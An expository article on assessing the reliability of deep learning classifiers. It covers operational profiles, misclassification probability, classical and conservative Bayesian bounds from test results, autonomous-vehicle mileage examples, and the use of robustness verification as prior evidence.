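# Conservative Bayesian Reliability Assessment of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Operational Profiles

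## The failure probability being assessed

A classifier is a program that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Many classifiers are deep neural networks, which learn their behaviour from labelled examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Any classifier of practical interest mislabels some inputs, so before putting one in a vehicle or a medical device, an engineer needs to know how often it will do so in service and how far to trust that figure. Reliability assessment tries to answer both questions. Software engineers were assessing the reliability of ordinary programs decades before anyone did so for neural networks, and most of the vocabulary comes from their work.

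### How often each input turns up

A program's failure probability depends on how it is used as well as on its code. Suppose a payroll program crashes whenever a surname contains an apostrophe. An office in Dublin will hit the bug every month and an office in Osaka may never see it, although both run the same code.

The pattern of use is called the operational profile. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, called it a "quantitative characterization of how a system will be used". Musa and Ackerman (1989), in *Quantifying Software Validation*, had already described it more plainly as the list of inputs with their relative frequencies. Slides by Musa (1999) show part of the profile for a telephone service, in which an answered voice call to a customer without a pager has probability 0.18, the same call unanswered 0.17, and a fax 0.15.

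The entries in Musa's profile are functions of a system. A classifier has only one function, so its profile has to go down to individual inputs. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for suppliers of the European Space Agency, defines the profile this way, with a probability for every point in the space of possible inputs. When the inputs vary continuously, the profile is a probability density.

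The profile also explains why the number of bugs is a poor guide to reliability. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of running. Removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2.

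### From failure on demand to misclassification per input

Some systems run continuously, like flight control software, and engineers give their reliability as failures per hour. Others act only when something calls on them, like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant. For these the usual measure is the probability of failure on demand (pfd), the chance that the system fails on one demand drawn at random from the operational profile. With a finite set of possible demands it is a sum:

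$$\mathrm{pfd} = \sum_{x} I(x \text{ causes a failure})\, Op(x)$$

Here $Op(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is the next demand, and the indicator $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The sum is the total probability of the demands on which the system fails.

A classifier that labels one image at a time fits this mould, with each image as a demand. Its pfd has a name of its own, the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), written λ. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, define it over a continuous input space $X$:

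$$\lambda = \int_{x \in X} I(x \text{ causes a misclassification})\, Op(x)\, dx$$

They also interpret λ as the fraction of inputs the classifier would get wrong in an endless series, with each input drawn independently from the operational profile.

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) note in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* that this failure probability equals what machine-learning researchers call a network's generalisation error (its expected error on inputs beyond the training set) when each mistake counts as 1, each correct answer counts as 0, and the inputs follow the operational profile. In practice, the last condition is often not met.

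A frozen network normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, but whether it will fail in use is still uncertain. Strigini and Littlewood give two reasons: nobody knows which inputs will arrive next, and nobody knows which inputs the program would fail on. The probability λ already accounts for the first. The second is why the assessor doesn't know λ, even though it is a fixed number for a fixed classifier and profile.

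A single failure probability may also be too coarse, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Dong and colleagues use the example of traffic lights, where reading red as green is dangerous and reading green as red is mostly a nuisance. The Bayesian model in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) therefore has two unknowns, the probabilities of a false positive and a false negative, which add up to the failure probability per classification. An assessor concerned only with dangerous errors can count only those in the integral, and the reasoning below still applies.

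### Inputs as tosses of a biased coin

Testing yields a count of right and wrong answers. To get from the count to λ, an assessor needs a model of how failures arise, and the standard one is the Bernoulli process: each input is a toss of the same coin, which comes up "failure" with probability λ. The number of failures $k$ among $n$ inputs then has a binomial distribution:

$$P(k \text{ failures in } n \text{ inputs}) = \binom{n}{k} \lambda^k (1-\lambda)^{n-k}$$

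For the observed $k$ and $n$, this expression is the binomial likelihood of λ, which the Bayesian methods in later sections start from.

According to Zhao, the coin model holds only if the tests are independent draws from one unchanging profile, the system stays the same, and the judge of its answers, human or automated, is correct. Dong and colleagues write as if independence were part of the definition of pmi. Zhao's later wording treats it as an assumption of the simple assessment, separate from the definition. This seems better, because the integral concerns a single draw. For example, a camera on a car has a well-defined λ even though each frame nearly repeats the one before, but the binomial formula is wrong for those frames because they are not independent.

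How wrong the independence assumption is depends on the system. Strigini and Littlewood think it is a reasonable approximation for a reactor's protection system, because demands come a long time apart. In flight control, successive sensor readings are strongly correlated, so they often treat a whole stretch of readings as one input. The same approach would suit the car, where one demand would be an encounter with a pedestrian instead of a single frame.

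### What a clean test run can establish

Consider the most welcome result, $n$ test inputs and no errors. If the true value of λ were exactly $p$, the chance of such a clean run would be $(1-p)^n$, and for any larger λ it would be smaller still. So if $(1-p)^n$ is at most 0.05, a clean run would be a surprise for every classifier with λ of $p$ or worse, and an assessor who sees one may claim "λ is at most $p$" at 95% confidence. In general, for confidence $c$, the condition is

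$$1-(1-p)^n \ge c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

A claim that the pmi is at most 0.01 at 95% confidence requires $0.99^n \le 0.05$, where $n$ is the number of inputs classified without error. Since $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.99 \approx 298.07$, the classifier must get 299 inputs right with no misclassifications. The required number is roughly three divided by the bound. A bound of 0.001 requires 2,995 inputs, and a bound of 0.0001 requires 29,956.

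The 95% confidence attached to 299 clean runs means that if λ were really above 0.01, fewer than one in twenty such test campaigns would come out clean. It does not mean that λ is below 0.01 with probability 95%, a claim that would need a prior, which is a probability distribution for λ from before the test. With a flat prior, which spreads belief evenly from 0 to 1, the required number of clean runs hardly changes. Strigini and Littlewood's table has 4,602 clean runs for a bound of 0.001 at 99%, against 4,603 from the classical formula. A flat prior is still an assumption, and an assessor using conservative Bayesian inference avoids it by taking the worst result over all the priors that fit a few stated beliefs.

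The other trap is extending the test after a failure. Allowing for one error raises the requirement from 299 inputs to 473. But an assessor who planned to test 299, saw one error and then continued to 473 has given the classifier two chances to pass, so the actual confidence is about 92%.

Strigini and Littlewood observe that a period without failure supports only about even odds of getting through another period of the same length. The flat prior gives a similar result here. After 299 inputs without failure, the chance that the next 299 also pass without failure is 300/599, just over one half.

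The bound also depends on how many errors are detected. If the people or programs that check the answers catch only 90% of them, the 299 clean results bound 0.9λ instead of λ, and the upper bound on λ rises from 0.01 to about 0.011. A bound of 0.01 would then require 332 clean results.

### Why test accuracy is usually a different number

A classifier's test error, the share of a test set that it gets wrong, is an estimate of λ from the same coin model. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* that this estimate rests on the assumption that the test set represents the operational profile. Often it does not, because test images commonly come from the same collection as the training data, and people who collect training data tend to balance the categories. They do this because they want decent performance on all categories and may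 not know how the classifier will be used.

For example, a classifier might misclassify 0.1% of daytime images and 5% of night images. On a test set split evenly between day and night, its expected error is 2.55%. An operator who drives at night 10% of the time would see an error of 0.59%, and one who drives at night 90% of the time would see 4.51%. Testing on more images from the same even mixture narrows the interval around 2.55% but doesn't bring the estimate closer to either operator's figure.

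An assessor who knows both mixtures can correct for this by reweighting the results. Zhao notes that test sets with deliberately added difficult cases can still be used if the estimator accounts for how rarely those cases occur in use. Without that correction, he considers benchmarks of curated hard tasks closer to debugging than to reliability testing. The correction is only as accurate as the profile it uses, and Strigini and Littlewood warn that the accuracy needed depends on the claim. A small discrepancy that barely affects a claimed failure rate of one in a thousand can invalidate a claim of one in a million.

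### Robustness, and the classifier that always answers "dog"

Labelled operational inputs are expensive, and collecting tens of thousands of them may not be feasible, so there is interest in another kind of evidence, which comes from testing the classifier on inputs close to ones that are already labelled.

A classifier is robust if small changes to an input don't change its answer. Researchers make "small" precise by fixing a distance and defining the norm ball around an input as all inputs within that distance of it. The Liverpool papers use the $L_\infty$ distance, the largest change to any single coordinate. For an image with pixel values between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 0.03 contains every image that differs from the original by at most 0.03 at each pixel. An adversarial example is an input inside the ball that the classifier labels differently from the centre.

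Verification treats robustness as a yes-or-no matter: either the ball contains an adversarial example or a proof rules one out. The alternative is probabilistic robustness, the chance that an input drawn from the region gets a particular label. For a classifier $M$, a region $\eta$ and a label $y$, Dong and colleagues write

$$R_M(\eta, y) = \int_{x \in \eta} I(M(x) = y)\, Op(x \mid x \in \eta)\, dx$$

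where $Op(x \mid x \in \eta)$ is the operational profile restricted to the region. If one input in a million within the ball is adversarial, the verifier's answer is a flat no, while the probabilistic measure is 0.999999.

For reliability, the second answer is more useful. Dong and colleagues argue that every real application tolerates some level of risk, and that a "no" alone doesn't show how serious the problem is. Their argument assumes that inputs come from ordinary use. An attacker who searches for the one bad input in a million will find it far more often than ordinary use would produce it, and Zhao separates security from reliability for this sort of reason.

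Neither version of robustness depends on the correct label. A classifier that answers "dog" for every picture has no adversarial examples in any ball, so a verifier will certify every ball, and its probabilistic robustness to the label "dog" is 1 throughout. If a tenth of the pictures it receives in use show dogs, its pmi is 0.9. Zhao and colleagues use this classifier to show that robustness evidence alone cannot support a reliability claim.

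Fixing $y$ as the true label of the region repairs the argument. Robustness then becomes astuteness, Yang and colleagues' term for the probability that the classifier gives the true label to an input drawn from the region. One minus astuteness, or unastuteness, is the pmi within that region. For the "dog" classifier it is 0 around pictures of dogs and 1 around everything else, as it should be. This definition requires someone to know the true label, and the label must hold across the whole region, so the region cannot be large.

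### The people, and two separate pieces of work

The statistical side of this work developed at the Centre for Software Reliability at City, University of London, where Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini wrote their guidelines. Xingyu Zhao took his doctorate there under Littlewood and Robin Bloomfield, according to his Wuhan University staff page, *Xingyu Zhao*, and he has been a professor at Wuhan since 2026. In between, he worked in the Smart Systems Group at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh and then moved to Liverpool, where Xiaowei Huang was working on the verification of neural networks. The UK Ministry of Defence's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) helped fund the 2020 and 2021 papers, the second through a project on autonomous underwater vehicles. Alec Banks of Dstl co-wrote both.

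The collaboration produced two distinct approaches. In 2020 Zhao and colleagues proposed using robustness verification to supply a limited prior belief about the pfd, and conservative Bayesian inference to update it with operational data. The second approach, a cell-based model, came in 2021, and Dong and colleagues extended it in an article whose journal version dates from 2022. The model divides the input space into small cells, estimates the unastuteness of each, and adds up the estimates, weighted by the operational profile.

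Zhao and colleagues present the 2021 model as an implementation of the 2020 idea and hope its output can serve as the prior knowledge that a Bayesian assessment needs. The model contains no prior and does no updating. It takes its upper bound on λ from a normal approximation, and it is cautious at some steps but not at others.

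## Conservative Bayesian inference from a limited prior belief

Feeding robustness evidence into a reliability claim, as the 2020 proposal for neural networks does, requires a way to reason from what an assessor believes before testing. In Bayesian statistics such beliefs take the form of a prior. Test results turn the prior into a posterior by shifting probability towards the values that predicted those results well. If $k$ of $n$ tests fail, the binomial likelihood of a value $x$, leaving out a constant that cancels, is $L(x) = x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$. With $F$ as the prior, the posterior confidence that λ is at most $p$ is

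$$P(\lambda \le p \mid \text{test results}) = \frac{\int_{[0,p]} L\, dF}{\int_{[0,1]} L\, dF}$$

The numerator adds up the likelihood, weighted by the prior, over the values of λ that make the claim true. The denominator does the same over all values of λ. The result is a probability that the claim is true, but it can be trusted only as far as $F$ can.

### What a complete prior assumes

To use this formula, an assessor has to supply the whole of $F$, with a probability for every range of λ however narrow, which few people can do. Assessors usually choose a standard distribution instead, either the uniform prior or the Jeffreys prior, a U-shaped distribution that some regulatory guidance suggests. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, object that such a choice brings in assumptions for which the assessor has no evidence.

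The objection matters mainly when there have been few or no failures, because after many failures different priors lead to nearly the same posterior. Suppose a company wants to claim, with 95% confidence, that its self-driving cars kill people no more often than human drivers do, which in the United States in 2013 meant 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. It needs 275 million miles without a death under the uniform prior and about 176 million under the Jeffreys prior, a difference due entirely to the choice of prior.

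The uniform prior can look cautious yet produce optimistic predictions, as Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) explain in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*. Suppose a program has an even chance of containing no faults, and that if it does have faults, its pfd is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A faulty program would then fail half its demands on average. Because a program that bad would fail almost at once, a few clean demands make high pfds very unlikely and leave the assessor close to certain that there are no faults. After 1,000 clean demands, their formulas give a 0.05% chance of any failure in the next 1,000. The least favourable prior with the same even chance of fault-freeness gives 17%. Under that prior, a faulty program fails about once in 1,100 demands, so it has a 41% chance of completing the first 1,000 without failure.

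### The least favourable prior

Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for a limited belief, such as "I am 90% confident that λ is at most 0.001". In symbols,

$$P(\lambda \le \varepsilon) = \theta$$

For a neural network, robustness verification is one possible source of ε and θ. The belief specifies only part of the prior. Someone who holds it might think λ is probably near 0.0002 or near 0.0009, and might expect the other 10% of cases to be mildly or extremely bad. Infinitely many priors are consistent with the belief, and each gives its own posterior confidence after testing. The assessor reports the lowest.

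Theorem 1 of Zhao and colleagues identifies the prior that fits the assessor's stated belief and gives the lowest confidence, after testing, that λ is at most $p$, for some $p$ above ε. If the true value of λ is $x$, the probability of $n$ tests without failure is $(1-x)^n$, which falls as $x$ grows. The stated belief requires a total probability of θ at or below ε. When testing produces no failures, the worst-case prior puts all of this probability at ε, where the tests strengthen it least. The remaining $1-\theta$ would support the claim if it lay between ε and $p$, so the prior puts it above $p$, but only just above, because failure-free tests would quickly reduce the weight of any probability placed much higher.

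The published proof has the same structure and also allows for failures. The mean value theorem for integrals lets Zhao and colleagues replace any allowed prior with one concentrated at three points (one at or below ε, one between ε and $p$, one above $p$) without changing the posterior confidence. They then show that removing the middle point always lowers the confidence, and finally slide the remaining two points to their worst positions. For a clean run the lowest confidence is

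$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

Setting this to at least $c$ and rearranging gives

$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}\right)^{n} \ge \frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n \ge \frac{\ln\dfrac{c(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\theta}}{\ln\dfrac{1-\varepsilon}{1-p}}$$

The left-hand inequality is easier to remember in terms of odds. The assessor starts with odds of θ to $1-\theta$ and needs odds of $c$ to $1-c$, and each failure-free test multiplies the odds by $(1-\varepsilon)/(1-p)$.

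Suppose a classifier has ε = 0.001 and θ = 0.9, and the claim is that λ is at most 0.01 at 95% confidence. The odds in favour of the claim have to grow from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of 2.11, which takes 83 inputs without a failure, where the classical method needs 299. With θ = 0.1, the odds start at 1:9 and have to grow by a factor of 171, which takes 569 inputs. Conservative inference therefore needs fewer tests than the classical method when the prior evidence is good, and none when θ already equals $c$.

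### Miles of driving

The worked example of Zhao and colleagues is about cars, where λ is the probability of a fatality per mile. They compare against a calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. Using the classical formula for clean runs, the report found that showing a fatality rate no worse than the human one at 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

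Zhao and colleagues suppose that the manufacturer aims for a rate a hundred times better than the human one, so ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and $p$ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. With θ = 0.9, the numerator of the formula for $n$ is ln 2.11 = 0.747 and the denominator is approximately $p - \varepsilon$ = 1.079 × 10⁻⁸. This gives $n$ = 69 million miles, or a little over three years for the same hundred cars. With θ = 0.1, the numerator is ln 171 = 5.14 and $n$ is 476 million miles. The two methods require the same mileage when θ is about 0.49.

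Most of the reduction in required mileage comes from θ. If the manufacturer were 90% confident that the car could never cause a death, the requirement would fall only from 69 million miles to 68.6 million. The level ε matters when it is close to the claim. If the manufacturer is 90% confident that the car is twice as safe as a human driver, the requirement rises to 137 million miles. If the believed level is 90% of the human rate, it rises to 686 million, far more than the classical method requires.

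The prior belief therefore replaces about 200 million miles of driving, and someone has to justify it by other means. A car's good driving record so far is not enough for 90% confidence in a rate of one death per nine billion miles. Zhao and colleagues suggest an architecture in which simple safety channels, built without machine learning and open to conventional verification, back up the learned driving functions. This could plausibly justify a strong belief for some vehicles, but they give no worked example of such an argument reaching 90% confidence at that death rate.

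Both mileages also share the weaknesses of the underlying comparison, which a more careful treatment of the prior doesn't fix. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, calls the RAND paper dated. He points out that each software update may invalidate earlier experience, that the human baseline varies widely and is hard to determine, and that companies have an incentive to choose a flattering one.

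### No claim below the believed level

The formula for $n$ holds only when $p$ is above ε. If $p$ is below ε, the worst-case prior can place all of θ between $p$ and ε, which is consistent with the stated belief but leaves no probability at or below $p$. No number of failure-free tests can then raise the confidence above zero. If $p$ equals ε, the confidence stays at θ however many tests the classifier passes. An assessor whose only belief concerns ε = 0.001 could see a classifier label a million inputs correctly and still have no support for a bound of 0.0009, although the classical method would support a bound of about 0.000003.

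Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) found the same floor in the first paper on the method, *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They thought a real expert would find it too conservative, since most people take a very long clean record as evidence of a very low failure probability. They describe two ways to reduce this conservatism. The expert can state a second belief about a smaller pfd, which lowers the floor, but experts are poor at judging the extreme tails of a distribution. Or the expert can assign a probability α to the program having no faults. In their tables, for an expert who is 90% confident that the pfd is at most 0.0005 and then sees 1,000 clean demands, the worst-case probability that the next demand fails is 0.00054 if α is 0, 0.00044 if α is 0.1, and 0.00019 if α is 0.5.

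Bishop and colleagues think experts would be more comfortable saying that a simple, formally verified program may have no faults than saying that a complex program certainly has faults but hardly ever fails. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*, later used the operating record of similar earlier systems as evidence that a program may be perfect. This work seems unlikely to help with a deep image classifier, because nobody expects one to be perfect. The floor therefore stays at ε unless there is evidence for a lower level.

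### When some tests fail

When failures have been observed, the likelihood $x^k(1-x)^{n-k}$ rises with $x$ to a peak at the observed failure rate $k/n$ and then falls, whereas without failures it falls steadily. The worst-case prior still puts probability $1-\theta$ just above $p$, or at $k/n$ if that is higher. But it now puts probability $\theta$ at whichever end of its range makes the observed failures less likely, usually the bottom end. The assessor's confidence that the car is good then becomes confidence that it is nearly perfect, which a single death almost refutes.

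If the bottom end were zero, one death would rule it out and the confidence would be zero from then on. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by adding a second belief, that λ is certainly at least some small value $p_l$. For cars they take $p_l$ = 10⁻¹⁵, because a tyre or an engine will occasionally fail catastrophically even if the software is perfect. In a run without failures, $p_l$ has no effect on the result. They compare methods for runs with failures as follows, in billions of miles, with θ = 0.9 and 95% confidence.

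| Method | 43 deaths, claim λ ≤ 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 death, claim λ ≤ 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ |
|---|---|---|
| Classical (RAND) | 4.97 | 0.243 |
| Uniform prior | 6.40 | 1.15 |
| Jeffreys prior | 6.33 | 0.948 |
| Conservative inference | 78.9 | 3.88 |

The classical row is not comparable with the others, because Kalra and Paddock were testing whether the cars are safer than human drivers, assuming that the true rate is 20% better than the human one. Their 4.97 billion miles would support a claim of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸, the human rate, but not the stricter 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ at the head of the column. An exact classical calculation for the claims in the table gives the same mileages as the uniform prior. The figure for one death also comes from a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when the expected number of failures is above 30. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises the RAND model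 and two others for relying on that approximation, which is inaccurate for low crash numbers. After one death in 243 million miles, the exact classical confidence that the cars are at least as safe as humans is about 74%.

With the claim fixed at the human rate for both methods, one death raises the exact classical requirement from 275 million miles to 435 million, and the conservative Bayesian requirement from 69 million to 1.56 billion. Much of the conservative increase comes from $p_l$. Lowering $p_l$ from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻¹⁸ adds another 630 million miles, and raising it to 10⁻¹² removes the same amount, although no one could tell these three values apart by observation. Zhao and colleagues would estimate $p_l$ from historical statistics of catastrophic hardware failures. Classifiers have no obvious equivalent, so an assessor who wants to allow for errors during testing will have to justify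 a value of $p_l$ in some other way. In the earlier classifier example, with $p_l$ set at one in a million, a single error raises the requirement from 83 inputs to 992.

Zhao and colleagues also ask how many extra clean miles a company must drive after a death to restore the claim it had before. If it had driven 69 million clean miles before the death, it needs about 1.5 billion more. A longer record supports a tighter claim, which takes more miles to restore, and their formula gives a peak of roughly 66 billion extra miles after a clean record of 21 billion. For longer records, the requirement falls to about 9 billion and then levels off towards 1/ε, or 9.2 billion miles, whatever the values of $c$ and θ. They call this limit a ceiling, but it is one only for extremely long records.

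### A different worst prior for each question

Assessors may want to know more than how confident they can be in a bound. Bishop and colleagues started from a different question, which arose in the early 1990s during the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain. The software in its main protection system was supposed to have a pfd no worse than 10⁻⁴, but the experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, and the regulators settled for 10⁻³. Part of the reasoning seems to have been that, for someone reasonably confident of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ is cautious enough to treat as the true value in the safety calculations for the whole plant.

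Bishop and colleagues asked when such a step is legitimate. The plant calculation should use the expected pfd, which is the probability, given everything the expert believes, that the program will fail on the next demand. Before any testing, the worst prior puts probability θ on a pfd of ε and the rest on a pfd of 1, meaning a program that always fails, so the expected pfd can be as high as $(1-\theta) + \theta\varepsilon$. To justify using 10⁻³, an expert would need 99.91% confidence that the pfd is at most 10⁻⁴. Failure-free demands lower the worst-case expected pfd quickly, because they rule out a program that always fails. For an expert with 99% confidence that the pfd is at most 0.0005, it falls from 0.0105 before testing to 0.00057 after 50 failure-free demands.

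Strigini and Povyakalo studied a third quantity, the probability that a system will survive a given number of future demands without failure. A probability of fault-freeness is especially useful for this because a fault-free program never fails. An assessor would otherwise have to show a pfd of about 10⁻⁵ to be 90% sure of surviving 10,000 demands, but a 90% probability of fault-freeness gives the same assurance. If the system then handles 10,000 demands without failure, the worst-case probability of surviving another 10,000 rises above 97%.

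These three quantities have different worst priors even when the belief and the test results are the same. Return to the classifier with 90% confidence in λ ≤ 0.001, and suppose it has labelled 20 inputs correctly. In each worst prior the 90% sits at 0.001, and only the position of the other 10% changes:

- just above 0.01, for the confidence that λ is at most 0.01;
- at about 0.050, for the expected value of λ;
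- at about 0.036, for the chance that the next 20 inputs all go right.

An assessor might work out the worst-case prior for the expected value and then, thinking it safe, reuse it to find the confidence in the bound of 0.01. This gives 96%, enough to stop testing if the requirement is 95%. The true worst case is 91.5%, and reaching 95% takes 83 inputs instead of 20. Zhao and colleagues plot examples of this mistake in both directions. The errors always make the system look more reliable, because the worst case is the least favourable value over all the allowed priors, and a prior worked out for a different quantity can at best match it.

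Bishop and colleagues also warned that one cannot find the chance of surviving $m$ demands by subtracting the worst expected pfd from 1 and raising the result to the power $m$. Unlike reusing the prior, which is dangerous, this shortcut errs on the safe side. It gives a valid but needlessly low figure, because the average of $(1-\lambda)^m$ is never less than $(1-\text{average } \lambda)^m$.

### The general solution of 2025

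For over a decade each new combination of belief, evidence and question needed its own proof. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solved a whole family at once. Their assessor divides the range from 0 to 1 into any number of intervals and gives each a probability $w_i$, then sees $s$ successes and $k$ failures and wants to know the chance that the next $m$ demands all succeed. They prove that each interval's probability can be treated as if it sat at a single point $x_i$, so that the problem reduces to finding the smallest value of

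$$\frac{\sum_i w_i\, x_i^k (1-x_i)^{s+m}}{\sum_i w_i\, x_i^k (1-x_i)^{s}}$$

with each $x_i$ somewhere in its own interval. Their Theorem 1 gives the positions. One special value of λ, above the observed failure rate, acts as an attractor: the probability in nearby intervals moves as close to it as the intervals allow. This is the most damaging kind of system for the assessor, bad enough to fail in the next $m$ demands and good enough to have produced the record so far. If there have been failures, a second special value, below the observed rate, repels probability, and the intervals beneath it have theirs at their lower ends. Both values satisfy an equation involving the worst-case answer itself, so a computer can find all three by repeated substitution instead of searching among priors.

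When there are no failures, only the attractor remains. If $m$ equals $s$, the worst-case chance of survival is then twice the probability that a system at the attractor would have passed the tests. This agrees with the 2013 result, in which a faulty program with a 41% chance of passing 1,000 demands gave an 83% worst-case chance of surviving the next 1,000.

The theorem can also be used to measure how much the shape of an ordinary prior alone affects a reliability claim. Salako and Muhammad take the uniform prior and keep only the probabilities it gives to λ being at most 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. To claim a 99% chance of surviving the next 46 demands, an assessor with the full uniform prior needs 4,602 failure-free demands, while an assessor who accepts only the three probabilities needs 46,861. The tenfold difference comes from how the uniform prior spreads probability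 within the intervals, and there is usually no evidence for that spread. As the intervals get narrower and more numerous, the conservative answer converges on the ordinary Bayesian one.

With only two intervals, any failure reduces the worst-case chance of survival to zero, regardless of the number of successes. The worst-case prior puts the lower interval's probability at λ = 0, which the failure rules out, and moves the rest towards λ = 1. With three or more intervals, the worst-case chance is positive but can never exceed $(1-y_2)^m$, where $y_2$ is the top of the second interval. In the 46-demand example, if $y_2$ is above about 0.0002, a single failure makes the 99% target impossible to meet, however many successes follow.

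### Objections to reasoning from the worst case

Salako and Muhammad argue that a result of zero after one failure in a hundred thousand demands, though it looks absurd, is no more pessimistic than the stated beliefs allow. An assessor who finds it absurd must believe something further, for instance that the software is very unlikely to be terrible, and stating that belief as another interval changes the answer. This seems right, but in practice the missing belief may be one that everyone holds and nobody can document.

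A related objection is that no real assessor believes the worst prior, which might say that λ is either exactly 0.001 or just over 0.01 with nothing in between. Salako and Muhammad agree, and say that the assessor's beliefs are the constraints and the two-point prior is only a pessimistic reading of them. The worst prior also changes as results come in, which would be odd for someone's opinion but is less odd for a bound. Each allowed prior is updated by Bayes' rule in the normal way, but a different one may give the bound after new results.

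Strigini and Povyakalo consider it an advantage that one failure destroys confidence built up over a long record, a property that has been criticised as fragility. They argue that when a product reputed to be practically free of design faults suffers a failure that may come from one, engineers normally withdraw it until they have fixed the fault or shown that it matters little, and the old argument no longer applies in either case. This reasoning suits a reactor's protection system but suits an image classifier much less well, because misclassifications are routine and an assessor has to be able to count them without starting again.

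*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) relates the method to robust Bayesian analysis, in which the analyst computes the highest and lowest posterior values over a set of priors and treats a narrow gap between them as a sign that the choice of prior hardly matters. In conservative inference, the analyst uses only the least favourable value and checks whether it is good enough to accept the system. That may be enough for a regulator who must say yes or no, but an unfavourable value alone doesn't show whether the system is bad or just poorly documented. Knowing the gap as well would help to distinguish the two.

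All these replies still require the assessor to choose θ, and the mileage is very sensitive to that choice. In the driving example, a θ of 0.94 requires 18 million clean miles and a θ of 0.85 requires 112 million. It is doubtful that anyone could justify one of these values of θ over the other. Salako and Muhammad suggest letting the assessor give a range for each probability instead of a single number. This is easy for a claim based on one belief and a clean record, because the worst case is always at the lower end of the range. An assessor who could say only that θ is between 0.85 and 0.94 would therefore need 112 million clean miles.

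## Turning robustness verification into a prior belief

An assessor applying conservative inference to a classifier needs values for ε and θ, and reasons for them that a regulator would accept. In their 2020 safety framework, Zhao and colleagues proposed drawing both from the work done on a network before it enters service, from collecting training data to verifying the finished product, which gives some initial confidence that its pmi is low. The idea follows Strigini and Povyakalo, who had treated evidence about how conventional software was developed as grounds for believing that it might have no faults.

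### Splitting the error into three parts

To connect each stage of development with the pmi, the framework uses a standard decomposition from learning theory. Let $\lambda^*$ be the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach on the task, and $\lambda_A$ the lowest that any network of the chosen architecture could reach, whatever its weights. Then

$$\lambda = \underbrace{(\lambda - \lambda_A)}_{\text{estimation error}} + \underbrace{(\lambda_A - \lambda^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\lambda^*}_{\text{Bayes error}}$$

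The Bayes error is above zero when the right label is uncertain. Suppose annotators disagree about 2% of the images a classifier will receive, and split 70 to 30 on each of them. The best possible classifier always gives the majority label, so it disagrees with a randomly chosen annotator on 0.6% of all images, which is the Bayes error. If the best network with the chosen layers has an error of 0.9%, the approximation error is 0.3%. If the trained network has a pmi of 2%, the remaining 1.1% is estimation error, which better training could in principle remove.

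Zhao and colleagues argue that developers of a safety-critical network should aim to reduce the approximation and estimation errors to zero. They compare this goal to John Rushby and Bev Littlewood's idea of "possibly perfect" software. On that view, the checks required by the aviation standard DO-178C are best understood as evidence that a program has no faults, which gives an assessor some confidence that its pfd is exactly zero. A "perfect" network would still make mistakes, but only the unavoidable ones, and θ would be the assessor's confidence that λ equals the Bayes error.

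This avoids the objection that nobody expects an image classifier to be free of errors, but there is little evidence for it. A programmer can prove that a small program meets its specification, but nobody can prove that training found the best weights for unseen inputs. Zhao and colleagues cite a result by Du and colleagues that gradient descent, the usual training method, can find a global minimum. But this is the minimum of the training error, and a network that fits every training image may still do badly on new ones. The Bayes error is also unknown in practice, and the framework's definition of the pmi assumes one true label per input, which would make the Bayes error zero.

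Zhao and colleagues say that quantifying the link between most development activities and the pmi is an open challenge. They sketch a way to do it only for robustness verification.

### Verified balls on a line

Their example uses inputs that are single numbers, so the input space is a stretch of line. To put figures on it, let the line run from 0 to 1, with every point equally likely to come up in use. The assessor has nine inputs with known labels. For each one, a verifier proves that the network gives the same answer everywhere within 0.05 of it. Each proof covers an interval of length 0.1, and if the intervals don't overlap, together they cover 0.9 of the line. The argument then goes:

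1. The next input lands in a verified interval with probability 0.9.
2. Inside an interval, the network gives the same label as at the centre.
3. If that label is right at the centre, and the true label doesn't change within the interval, the answer is correct.
4. The network can therefore err only on the uncovered tenth of the line, so λ is at most 0.1.

In general, ε is the probability under the operational profile that an input falls outside every verified ball. Zhao and colleagues mistakenly call this probability a "lower bound" on the generalisation error λ, but their inequality, λ ≤ ε, correctly makes it an upper bound. It cannot be a lower bound because the network may also classify every uncovered point correctly, in which case λ is 0.

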